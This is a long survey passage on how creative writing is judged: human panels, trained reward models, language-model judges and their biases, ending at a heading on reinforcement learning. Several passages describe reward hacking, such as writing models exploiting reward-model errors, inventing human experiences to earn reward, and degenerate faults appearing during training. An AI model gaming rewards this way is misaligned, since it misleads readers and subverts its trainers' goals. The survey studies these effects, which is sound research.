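Expert panels are expensive, but cheaper judges don't always give similar ratings. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), 10 experts and 106 non-experts scored 205 poems, and the two groups' scores correlated at only 0.22. A follow-up, *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009), found a correlation of 0.71 for short stories, so the need for experts seems to depend on the kind of writing.

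Critics also say the method is circular. If expert agreement defines creativity, experts who all learned the same rules will agree closely, and the method can't detect what they all miss. The scores are also relative to the set being judged, so a 5 among school poems can't be compared with a 5 among published ones.

### What a short comparison leaves out

None of these formats would have caught the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's models, and even a mild preference can spread such a habit widely. Suppose a starting model ends half its stories with a wistful look at the horizon, and readers prefer such endings 55% of the time, other things being equal. The reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. With β = 0.1, the exact solution for preference optimization makes the horizon endings 7.4 times as likely as the others. Someone reading the model's stories would then find the same ending in 88% of them,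 even though every judge's preference was mild and reasonable.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, observed a similar conflict among human writers. Some could ask GPT-4 for up to five ideas before writing a very short story. Readers rated this group's stories about 8% more novel than those from unaided writers, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Readers scored each story individually, so their ratings could not reflect this similarity.

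Long plots are hard to judge from excerpts, because a 450-word excerpt is only half a percent of a 90,000-word novel. Few studies have tested whole novels directly, partly because reading them takes so long. At 250 words a minute, comparing two excerpts takes under four minutes, while comparing two novels takes twelve hours. For 5,000 comparisons, that is about 300 hours of reading for excerpts and 60,000 for novels. Asking readers what they would give up to see the next part, as Abel and Johnson did, is a quicker way to learn whether a plot is holding their interest, though it doesn't show whether the ending satisfies them.

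### Is the label effect an error?

Il Foglio calls the extra value people place on human authorship "an aesthetic prejudice", and one that is almost impossible to recognize in oneself. The argument for removing it from the data is that the words are the same under both labels, so the difference in ratings can't come from the writing. Many readers also can't identify the human story without help, so they are rewarding a belief about the author that may be false.

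The opposing argument is that readers respond to a text's meaning, which depends partly on who wrote it. "I buried my brother in March" reports a death when a memoirist writes it, but not when a model generates it. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, the label also changed how readers understood the story. Those who thought ChatGPT had written it were 8.5 percentage points more likely to expect the professor to turn to AI and be happier with the result. The two researchers compare authorship to handmade goods, which sell for more than machine-made ones that work just as well. Publishers also seem to take authorship seriously, since writers have lost book deals after being accused of using AI, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026).

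Readers' stated preferences also seem to match their ratings better than Il Foglio suggests. About 37% of Abel and Johnson's readers said they would offer more for human writing. The AI label lowered this group's quality ratings by half a standard deviation, but made almost no difference among readers who said they valued both equally. The question came after the ratings, so some readers may have been justifying a low score they had already given. Even so, most people who marked the story down for its authorship were willing to say that they valued human writing more.

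Not all of their reasons justify a lower score. Of the readers who valued human writing more, 81% said it was more meaningful, which could be a judgment about the story. But 64% were concerned about writers' livelihoods, which is a good reason to buy a human author's book but has no bearing on how complex its characters are.

Hiding authorship labels from the readers who rate training texts makes sense on either view, because training can't give a model's drafts a human author. If readers marked down texts labeled as AI, and a reward model was trained on their ratings without seeing the labels, it would learn to penalize whatever features distinguish AI prose. The writing model could then earn reward by inventing human experiences, such as a childhood or a brother's death. Hiding the labels doesn't remove the problem entirely, because readers still guess who wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*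 (2026) examines Amazon reviews whose writers suspect AI authorship without any label.

The disagreement matters more when someone interprets a blind test that the AI story won. The AI story was better if authorship is irrelevant to quality. But if authorship is part of a work's value, the readers lacked information they would have wanted, and a publisher who wants to know how much readers would value the book has to tell them who wrote it.

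## Reward models trained on writing preferences

After choosing judges and a question format, the developer of a writing reward model collects preference pairs, removes unreliable ones and sets some aside for testing. The developer then trains a language model on the rest and reports its accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs where it picks the text the judges preferred, so guessing would score 50%.

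Scalar reward models, which output a single number, read one text at a time. The Bradley–Terry formula gives their training loss for each pair:

loss = −ln P(chosen text beats rejected text)

If both texts have the same reward, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen text's reward is 2 higher than the other's and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 lower, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training. A generative reward model usually takes both texts as input together and outputs "A" or "B", sometimes after a paragraph of reasoning.

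Both designs can learn only what the labels contain, and developers have obtained labels for writing in very different ways.

### Labels from edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, asked professional writers to edit AI text instead of choosing between texts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 wrote 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction, averaging 205 words. Eighteen writers with creative-writing training made 8,035 edits to them, producing the LAMP corpus (Language model Authored, Manually Polished). The writers assigned each edit to one of seven kinds of fault, which the researchers had condensed from 50 labels that eight writers came up with in a pilot study.

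| Fault | Typical problem | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | run-on sentences, missing transitions | 20% |
| Unnecessary exposition | explaining what readers can infer | 18% |
| Cliché | a realization that settles "like a heavy blanket" | 17% |
| Purple prose | ornate language that conveys little | part of the remaining 17% |
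| Lack of specificity and detail | generalities where a scene needs particulars | part of the remaining 17% |
| Tense inconsistency | drifting between past and present | part of the remaining 17% |

A paragraph and its edited version make a cleaner preference pair than two unrelated drafts. If a reader prefers a funny first-person story about a family dinner to a solemn third-person one, the humor, the narrator, the ending or one good line might explain the choice, and a reward model needs many pairs to separate these explanations. An edited paragraph keeps its subject and most of its wording, and in LAMP it differs from the original in about eight places. In one edit, the original described an expressway as "a concrete behemoth that cast long shadows over the desolate landscape", and the writer shortened this to say that it "cast a long shadow".

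Edits are also useful when every draft is bad, because an editor supplies something better than any of them. The LAMP writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing, which indicates absolute quality in a way that choosing between drafts does not. They used the scale very differently (one writer's median score for unedited paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2), so the researchers rescaled each writer's scores to the same average and spread.

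Each pair's label is correct only if the edit improved the paragraph. To check this, twelve of the writers ranked the original, a colleague's edit and a language model's edit without knowing which was which. The colleague's edit came first in 65% of rankings and the original came last in 60%. Combined with the average ranks, these figures imply that the colleague's edit beat the original between 76% and 85% of the time. An individual expert would therefore agree with most of the labels but reverse roughly a fifth of them.

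In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), the same researchers trained the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) on an enlarged LAMP. Each of 1,000 training paragraphs yielded four examples: the two versions together, in both orders, and each version alone with its score. The best WQRM, built on the small model ModernBERT, reached 74.3% accuracy on a benchmark of 4,729 pairs from five datasets. GPT-4o reached 40.9% with no examples in its prompt, largely because it preferred AI text to human text.

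The 74.3% is an average of five very different results. WQRM scored 99.8% on a set of human texts paired with AI ones, but the AI detector Pangram scored 100% there, so WQRM's score is weak evidence that it can judge quality. WQRM beat Pangram by 73% to 57% on held-out LAMP pairs, and by 67% to 47% on pairs in which people had written both passages, so it must have learned something besides how to spot AI. It scored 51% on votes by ordinary users of LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. That result fits the earlier finding that experts and general readers prefer different things, though the votes may reflect more than writing quality.

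The researchers then tested how well WQRM chooses among revisions. For each of 100 AI drafts, a model trained on LAMP's edits proposed 20 revisions, and WQRM picked the best. Nine professional writers ranked WQRM's pick against the first draft and a random revision. WQRM's pick had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.26 for the draft and 2.09 for the random revision. The writers agreed with WQRM's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer's agreement rose with the score gap, from 55% for gaps of half a point or less to 80% for gaps above three points.

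All of this work concerns single paragraphs. In LAMP, 74% of the edits replaced existing wording, and a reward model can't learn whether a plot works from phrase swaps in 200 words of prose.

### Labels from votes

Editors earned $100 for every 25 paragraphs, but votes on stories already posted online cost almost nothing and cover whole stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) contains 43,827 training pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and others vote on them. Its test set contains another 2,480 pairs, from 2023 onwards.

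Raw vote counts make poor labels, so the researchers dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose counts differed by less than 25%. Stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the more popular story was posted later. The longer story still won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

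Filtering the training data helped more than keeping the discarded pairs would have. In tests with a small model, the training sets without the full filters were larger, at 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, but accuracy leveled off at about 65% without the posting-time rule and about 70% without the length balancing. The model trained without length balancing also strongly preferred the longer story.

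With the filtered pairs, the best scalar and generative reward models both reached 78% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Detailed inner thoughts, dark humor and self-referential storytelling predicted a win, while sustained first-person narration predicted a loss. The researchers also read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. A reward model trained on these votes will therefore favor what this forum enjoys, and votes also depend on things like an author's reputation.

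Fein and colleagues also tested a reward model on new AI stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 online readers compared the story the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They chose the highest-scored story 56.4% of the time. This is a weak result when the two stories are the top and bottom of 64, though the researchers take it as validation. Perhaps the reward model was bad at judging AI prose, or the 64 stories were too alike to differ much in quality.

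### Labels built mostly by machine

For *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) assembled about 100,000 pairs of much longer stories, averaging 2,800 words, mostly without asking people to judge them. About 6,000 pairs match two human stories from Douban, a Chinese website, with the more widely read one as the winner. In another 30,000, a human story beats a version that a language model made worse, for example by changing the ending. In 10,000 more, language models wrote both stories, but had a human text to work from only when writing the winner. The researchers checked the assumptions behind these last two methods on only 20 samples each. For the remaining half or so, either a language model picked the winner or a larger model's story counted as better than a smaller one's.

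The researchers had first tried pairing human stories with AI ones. The resulting reward model scored below 30% on their benchmark, where guessing scores 25%. They suspect it had learned superficial differences between human and AI prose. But the human story is the right answer to 509 of the benchmark's 1,133 questions, so a model that recognized human writing and guessed on the rest would score about 59%. The model probably learned something narrower, such as the quirks of particular websites.

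The benchmark, StoryRMB, tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four stories. StoryReward, the model trained on the final pairs, scored 75.0%, and the best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. These scores aren't comparable with accuracy on pairs, because a model that picks the best of four stories 75% of the time ranks the best story above another in 75% to 92% of pairwise comparisons.

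Language models also helped write the answer key for the 624 questions with only AI stories. Four models ranked the stories, but people did the ranking for the 230 questions where the models disagreed strongly. People also checked the models' rankings for the rest and kept them when they couldn't decide. A separate automatic scoring method matched the answer key on 94% of the AI-only questions but on 54% of the questions where a human story was the right answer. The AI-only questions may therefore largely measure agreement with other language models.

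A further test avoids this problem. Human annotators ranked 16 AI stories for each of about 100 premises, and different reward models selected one story per premise as the best. The annotators ranked StoryReward's selection below a competing model's in fewer than 30% of cases.

### WritingPreferenceBench

Reward models score well on general benchmarks partly by catching errors. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) designed WritingPreferenceBench, presented in *Beyond Correctness*, to remove this advantage. It has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres from poetry to product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts. After faulty texts were screened out, 11 trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative). A pair was included only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least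 one point and the texts did not differ too much in length.

| Type of judge | Average, both languages | Best single result |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models (4) | 52.7% | 62.6% |
| Prompted language models (14) | 53.9% | 68.7% |
| Generative reward models (3) | 64.6% | 81.8% |

The paper's main comparison is between the scalar models' average of 52.7% and a generative score of 81.8% that comes from one model's English result. That model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative models ranged from 50.3% to 62.6%. On average, the generative models led by 12 points, not the 29 in the paper's comparison. In English, the best scalar model did as well as the second-best generative one. Another scalar model, AceMath, was built to grade mathematics, and its English scores are identical to a different model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying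 error.

The length control was also loose. The winning English texts average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. A few very long winners account for much of this gap, since the medians are 962 and 792, but a judge that favors longer texts could still benefit from the remaining difference.

Accuracy varied greatly by genre. Ying and colleagues highlight scores from 18.2% to 81.8% as evidence that reward models rely on brittle, genre-specific rules. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where the scores fit a test of only 11 pairs, which would mean 2 and 9 correct answers. The English scriptwriting results are harder to attribute to chance. They seem to rest on 23 pairs, and 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%. Three of them got only 4 pairs right, and random guessing would get 4 or fewer right about once in 800 tries. The judges apparently applied similar standards to scripts,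 which differed from the annotators' standards. The annotators' guidelines for scripts asked about stage directions, sound effects and props, which might explain some of the difference.

### Why reasoning might help

*UniCreative* (2026) argues for generative reward models that write their own criteria for each prompt. A scalar model has to reduce a story to one number without seeing the alternative, whereas a generative model can work out what the prompt calls for and then compare the two texts directly, so that it judges a eulogy and a parody by different standards. The paper adds that such models should be harder to exploit. The story judge in *Rewarding Creativity* assesses coherence, originality, emotional engagement and adherence to the outline before it chooses between stories.

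The experiments are less encouraging. On LitBench, a generative model that gave only its verdict scored 78%, and adding reasoning lowered this to 72%. On WritingPreferenceBench, prompted reasoning models did no better than prompted models without special reasoning abilities. Explanations did help in the WQRM experiments, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on pairs improved from 57.6% to 67.3% when it learned to produce explanations with its verdicts. But it did slightly better, at 70.2%, when it only read explanations during training and wrote none.

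One possible reason for these mixed results is that bad reasoning often leads to the right verdict. A model comparing two stories might praise one for a metaphor that isn't there and still have an even chance of choosing the winner. When it does choose correctly, training that rewards correct verdicts reinforces the false praise. Bad reasoning in a mathematical proof is much less likely to reach the right answer by luck.

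Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to fix this by grading the reasoning too. They use 12,000 human critiques to train a checker, which lists the key points a good critique of a given pair should make. If the reward model's critique gets m of these points right, omits u and misstates e, its grade is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with three points right, one missing and one misstated gets a grade of 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model gets a bonus proportional to this grade, but only if its verdict is also correct, so a good critique that ends in the wrong choice gets no bonus. The checker can then grade critiques for 48,000 further pairs that have only a verdict. This method beat training on verdicts alone on all seven benchmarks in the study, including LitBench, though the training data included LitBench's training pairs. Reasoning may therefore need its own training signal to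 help reliably.

### Taste, or one team's standard?

The 81.8% result could mean that RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B has a general sense of good writing, or that its criteria happen to resemble one team's guidelines. Only four annotators worked on the English texts, after eight hours of training that included discussing their disagreements on 50 practice examples. The training makes their labels consistent, but it also teaches them to apply the same standard, and the agreement filter then removes many of the pairs on which they still differ. The model didn't train on their labels, so it can't have memorized their preferences, but a model that writes out criteria is well suited to matching annotators who follow a list of criteria.

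The 81.8% result may not be stable. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 59.8% for the same model on the same benchmark, and 63.2% for the best model tested. Mixing the two languages doesn't explain the gap, because Ying and colleagues' figures would average 79% across all 1,800 pairs. Different prompts or settings might explain it. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 81.8% figure is weak evidence for any claim about taste.

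A second group of annotators, with different training and no shared guidelines, could relabel the same pairs. If the model matched their labels about as well as it matched the original ones, it would have learned something broader than one team's standard. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) already uses 263 of these pairs, with their existing labels, to test other judges.

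### What held-out accuracy leaves open

An accuracy of 70% may be poor or nearly perfect, depending on how much the judges disagree. Suppose a share p of readers prefer the more popular text in every pair. The best possible reward model always names that text, and it predicts a random reader's choice with accuracy p. Two random readers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Putting this into the formula for kappa, with chance agreement at 50%, gives kappa = (2p − 1)², so

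best possible accuracy = (1 + √kappa) / 2

In the experiment with imitations of admired authors, the ceiling would be between 82% and 91% for experts, whose kappas were 0.41 to 0.67, and between 64% and 75% for general readers, whose kappas were 0.08 to 0.26. Both ceilings are lower if readers disagree more on some pairs than on others.

Benchmarks raise this ceiling by leaving out pairs that are close in quality. LitBench drops pairs with similar vote counts, and WritingPreferenceBench drops pairs on which the annotators split or gave similar scores. High accuracy on the remaining pairs doesn't show how well a reward model judges close ones, and two drafts by the same writing model will often be close.

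Reward models also transfer badly to other kinds of text.

| Reward model | Labels | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM | Experts' edits to AI paragraphs | 73% | 51% on LM Arena votes; 24% on StoryRMB, where chance is 25% |
| LitBench | Votes on human stories | 78% | 48% on LAMP pairs; 67% on pairs of human passages |

The LitBench model's best results outside its own benchmark were on human writing, the kind of text it was trained on. WQRM was trained on paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, while StoryRMB's stories average about 3,000 words. The benchmarks also use different standards for better writing, so a low score can reflect a different standard as well as unfamiliar text.

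Optimization is a harder test for a reward model because it searches for texts the model overrates. An error that affects one pair in a thousand barely changes accuracy, but a writing model trained on the reward can learn to exploit that error in every story. Xia and colleagues noticed a possible weakness of this kind in StoryReward. The stories it picked contained more extremely short and extremely long sentences than the benchmark's preferred stories, and the excess was slightly larger when it picked wrongly. A writing model trained on this reward could learn to alternate fragments with very long sentences whether or not the story benefits.

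Picking the best of 20 revisions, as WQRM did, applies only mild optimization pressure. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning, new faults appeared almost at once. Their system had flagged characters exchanging dramatic lines that contradicted each other by step 10, stray Chinese characters and broken words in the middle of English sentences by step 15, and stories of more than 2,000 words that kept adding epilogues by step 25. Testing on held-out pairs of ordinary stories would be unlikely to catch such faults, since few people post stories with garbled text in the middle of a sentence.

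## Language models as judges of creative writing

A developer can ask a general language model which story is better instead of training a reward model. This judge has no special training for the task, so its standards come from its earlier training and the wording of its prompt.

### Turning a general model into a judge

The simplest way to use a language model as a judge is to ask it for a score. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, a story and the definition of one quality, such as surprise. They asked it for a whole number from 1 to 5, a short justification and an excerpt as evidence. The model scored each of 11 qualities in a separate conversation. In early trials it had scored them all at once, and the scores for different qualities were too similar to distinguish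 a fluent but derivative story from a rough but inventive one.

A pairwise judge compares two stories and picks the better one. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) ended their prompt just before the answer and compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B. This method works even with base models, which can't reliably follow instructions.

A rubric breaks the verdict into criteria. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu et al., 2025) uses one for Chinese greetings, such as New Year messages. Language quality and creativity each count for 30% of the total, emotional resonance and cultural appropriateness for 15% each, and richness of content for 10%. A greeting gets 1 to 3 points on each criterion and passes if its weighted average is at least 2. One that gets 3 for language quality, 1 for creativity and 2 for everything else averages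 exactly 2, so a polished greeting can pass with the lowest creativity score.

The questions in a rubric also favor some kinds of writing over others. The table paraphrases four of the 14 questions in *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023).

| Question | Story it could mark down |
|---|---|
| Does the ending feel natural and earned? | One that deliberately withholds a resolution |
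| Does the story offer diverse perspectives? | A monologue by a single narrator |
| Is the form original? | A skillful retelling in a traditional mythic structure |
| Is the use of metaphor, idiom or allusion sophisticated? | One in deliberately plain prose |

The researchers acknowledge the first three problems and add that their experts' background in "highbrow" fiction may have built in a Western literary bias. Scales can also build in bias. In *LLM Review* (2026), GPT-4o scores science-fiction stories from 0, for possible plagiarism of poor quality, to 5, for highly creative writing of good quality. A well-written but derivative story has no obvious place on that scale.

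A judge can also write new criteria for each prompt, as *UniCreative* proposes for reward models, but then the standards come from the model.

### Fourteen yes/no tests

*Art or Artifice?* introduces the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, named after a 1960s psychological test of creative thinking. Eight people who teach, study or write fiction proposed 126 measures of creativity, which the researchers condensed into 14 yes/no tests. Ten other experts applied these tests to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 from one-sentence plot summaries of those stories.

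The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, against 30.0% for Claude's, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's. The experts' agreement on individual tests averaged a kappa of 0.41, and the total number of passes they gave each story correlated at 0.69. Much of that correlation could come from the difference between the professional stories, which passed about 12 tests, and the AI stories, which passed about three. The correlation doesn't show whether the experts would rank two AI stories in the same order.

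The three models then judged the stories using the same tests. The prompts instructed them to list evidence before answering, such as the details that appeal to each of the five senses. Their average kappa against the experts' majority verdict was 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude. Several kappas on individual tests were exactly zero, which happens when a judge gives every story the same answer, so the models may have answered yes nearly every time.

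### Newer judges

Those models are several generations old, but later results are also mixed. Tutone and colleagues collected 100 human stories from Reddit and 100 stories written by five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their 115 readers rated the human stories 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama rated the same two groups 4.90 and 5.00. It gave every AI story full marks on six of the 11 qualities rated.

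Llama also did poorly at ranking the human stories. Tutone and colleagues measured its agreement with readers using Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. These figures probably understate Llama's agreement with readers somewhat, because each story had only about two readers, so their average rating is noisy. Also, 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers and could choose to read the human stories in an Italian translation by Gemini 3 Pro, so some may have been rating partly machine-made prose.

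In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores closely matched those of human raters, while GPT-4o tended to score AI texts above human ones. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), describes a test of three judges on 200 stories. Their agreement with people was fair to moderate, and Gemini 3 Flash did best. On WritingPreferenceBench, however, prompted judges averaged barely above chance.

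Model judges can also share a blind spot, and adding more judges of the same sort does not correct it. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) compared a group of model judges with two scholars on 150 AI-written poems. The model judges failed to penalize serious faults of prosody that the scholars found in the poems by Gemma, Google's open model.

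### Length, position and familiar prose

Nik Khah and Bahreini measured several biases in two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. Each judge compared 200 pairs of very short stories. When asked which story was better, the final Zephyr judge was about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a story if its length doubled, while the final OLMo-2 judge was about 11 points less likely to (taking the paper's logarithms as natural). A standard penalty for long stories would therefore correct the Zephyr judge's bias but worsen the OLMo-2 judge's. A length cap cut some stories off mid-sentence, so part of the apparent bias against length could be a bias against missing endings.

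The order in which stories are shown also affects the judge's choice. When the final OLMo-2 judge had to pick the more creative of two stories, swapping their order changed its probability for the same story by 37 percentage points on average, up from 15 for the base model. The usual remedy is to show both orders and average the results. This cancels a fixed preference for one position, but if the judge answers "A" both times, the average is a tie and the comparison provides no information.

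Many researchers suspect that language models favor their own writing when they act as judges. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this self-preference in 20 models and found that more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. Scoring separate dimensions in a structured way cut the bias by 31.5% on average. Tutone and colleagues found that Llama preferred AI stories and called this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it must have been responding to something that prose from different models has in common.

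Language model judges may favour predictable writing. Llama tended to give higher originality scores to stories whose words it found easier to predict, which is nearly the opposite of what originality means. Nik Khah and Bahreini did not detect that training strengthened this preference in their judges, although it might be expected to, since training also makes a model's own writing more predictable. Their upper estimate was a shift of about five percentage points towards the more predictable story, even when the two stories differed widely in predictability.

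Liking predictable prose is not always a mistake, either. A judge may mark down surprising text because it makes no sense. The two researchers tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality by making Zephyr choose its words more randomly. One of the resulting stories includes a description of a river on a map, followed by a question about how the river can be missing from it. Reading eight pairs without knowing which story was which, the researchers judged the more predictable story better in six.

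A judge that gives every story full marks provides no training signal, because training depends on differences between rewards. Pairwise comparison forces the judge to choose, but if two drafts are very similar, it may choose based on the order in which they are presented.

### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether GPT models mistake ornate language for literary quality. He started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He made many variations by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and had the models rate them out of 10. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the models gave high ratings even to near-gibberish such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath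 fluorescent hum", including when their reasoning features were turned on.

After Heilig published his first experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT's output described some of his phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspects that OpenAI had trained the model to recognize them. He still found the effect in later tests, which covered models up to GPT-5.4, released in 2026. If OpenAI did train the model this way, the training taught it about particular phrases without changing its taste.

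Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who was not involved in the research, told the news agency AFP that people may not be so different from the models. Some readers admire prose they can't follow. Having general and expert readers rate Heilig's sentences would show how much their ratings differ from the models'.

The word "creative" may be part of the problem. As a basic check, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words they had shuffled. One early Zephyr judge chose the shuffled copy 87% of the time when asked which text was more creative, but chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was better. The researchers suggest that the judge took "creative" to mean "unusual". Both base models had passed the check with either word, so this confusion arose during post-training.

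Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, found that a judge's explanations can be misleading about what affects its scores. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, praised the vocabulary of famous literary passages, but replacing it with simpler words lowered the scores by only 0.4 points out of 10, compared with 2.8 for simplifying the structure and 2.3 for making the voice generic. Fancy vocabulary therefore contributed little to the scores, at least for this judge and these five passages.

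The judge also recognized four of the five literary texts in Moëll's main test, naming the writer or the work in its reasoning. Those four averaged 9.5, and the fifth, by James Baldwin, scored 8. One unrecognized text is far too few to establish a bias, but hiding the author's name evidently doesn't guarantee a blind test if the judge was trained on the text.

### Leaderboards scored by models

EQ-Bench runs a public creative-writing leaderboard with a Claude model as the judge. It cuts each text to 4,000 characters to limit the effect of length and shows the judge each pair in both orders. Its criteria penalize showy vocabulary and overly poetic, incoherent prose, the weaknesses Heilig exploited. The site warns that it doesn't correct for any preference the judge has for its own writing. EQ-Bench also counts the words and phrases each model repeats across its outputs, which can reveal habits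 like the goblin metaphors.

Another public leaderboard replaced its 0-to-10 rubric scores with pairwise comparisons in April 2026. Models write stories that must include the same ten elements, such as a character, an object and a motivation. Several judges then compare the stories, and the organizers subtract the average advantage a story gets from being shown first. GPT-5.4 took the top two places among 23 entries, at two different reasoning settings. The order below first place depends partly on the statistical method, since the Bradley–Terry formula would put Claude Opus 4.7 second instead of third.

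Neither ranking includes readers' votes, so a high place means that language models rated a model's stories highly. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* tests the judges indirectly. It has them score stories from 19 models on 36 criteria and reports how well the results correlate with LM Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers of every kind. A judge's scores could therefore match the LM Arena ranking because they reflect the models' general ability rather than the quality of their stories.

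Surge AI built a leaderboard from more than 5,000 blind comparisons judged by expert writers. The company argues that LM Arena's voters often decide within seconds and miss continuity errors, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair. Surge sells human evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Model judges also have trouble with context, and none in Nik Khah and Bahreini's tests reliably noticed when a story answered the wrong prompt.

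### The case for model judges

The strongest practical argument for using a model as the judge is cost. An expert took about half an hour to apply the 14 tests to one story and cost $20. Judging 5,000 stories this way would take 2,500 hours and cost $100,000, while a model could score them in an afternoon for a small fraction of the price. The judge need not be the most expensive model. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of correcting bias on general tasks and found that a mid-priced model with the right correction could beat the leading models.

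Model judges can also be very consistent. *SAGE* (2026) reports agreement above 94% on literary interpretation after several rounds of structured review, but all the verdicts came from GPT-5-mini, so the figure measures how often one model agrees with itself. In *Better Literary Translation* (2026), four models agreed on 88.9% of comparisons between translation systems. They agreed much less about individual passages, with a tau of 0.47 between the Claude and Qwen judges, for example. Averaging over many texts removes much of the noise. Training depends on verdicts about single drafts, so a judge that is good enough for a leaderboard may still be too erratic to train on.

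A judge can agree with readers as often as they agree with each other without being very accurate. If 70% of readers prefer the same story in every pair, two random readers agree 58% of the time. A judge that picks the more popular story in only 70% of pairs also agrees with a random reader 58% of the time. Readers disagree about fiction enough that a mediocre judge can be as useful as one more reader.

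A language model judge can't easily replace a large panel of readers, because adding readers makes the panel's verdict more reliable, while running the same model again would repeat the same quirks.

### A judge as the training signal

Wei and colleagues compared a language-model judge with a reward model as training signals. They used GRPO with each to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Chinese greetings.

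Language models labeled the data for the reward model by debating each greeting. An advocate argued for the greeting, a critic argued against it, a third model reached a verdict and a fourth reviewed the reasoning. This produced 7,896 preference pairs. Without the critic, the system accepted every good greeting but was right only half the time overall. Without the advocate, it accepted only 7.4% of the good ones. This suggests that a judge's verdict can depend heavily on whether it is prompted to look for strengths or faults.

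For the language-model judge, the researchers refined a prompt instead. One model wrote bad greetings designed to pass as good, the judge tried to spot them, and another model analyzed the judge's mistakes and suggested improvements. The finished judge gave a reward of 1 or 0.

| Training | Popular occasions | Ordinary occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen model) | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 90.0% | 86.2% |
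| Fine-tuning, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Language-model judge alone | 95.0% | 92.4% |

The figures are the percentage of greetings that trained human evaluators accepted. Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge gives better results, but its lead is 0.4 percentage points on popular occasions and 1.2 on ordinary ones. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests about 500 greetings per cell. If so, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The judge's clearer advantage is simplicity, since training with it worked without fine-tuning on examples first, whereas training with the reward model alone failed to converge.

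On a test set of 1,000 good and 1,000 bad greetings, the judge accepted 977 of the good ones and, by the paper's precision figure, about 267 of the bad. The labels came from how often people clicked on and copied each greeting, so "bad" here partly means unpopular. A writing model could in principle have learned to produce the kind of bad greeting the judge accepts. There is little sign that it did, because on popular occasions the human evaluators' acceptance rate rose almost as much as the judge's, which went from 56.0% to 96.6%. However, the evaluators used the same five-part rubric as the judge, and a greeting leaves much less room for exploiting a judge than a story does.

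## Reinforcement learning against writing rewards

Most teams that train models to write stories use the same algorithm that Wei and colleagues used for greetings, group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

### One training step with four stories

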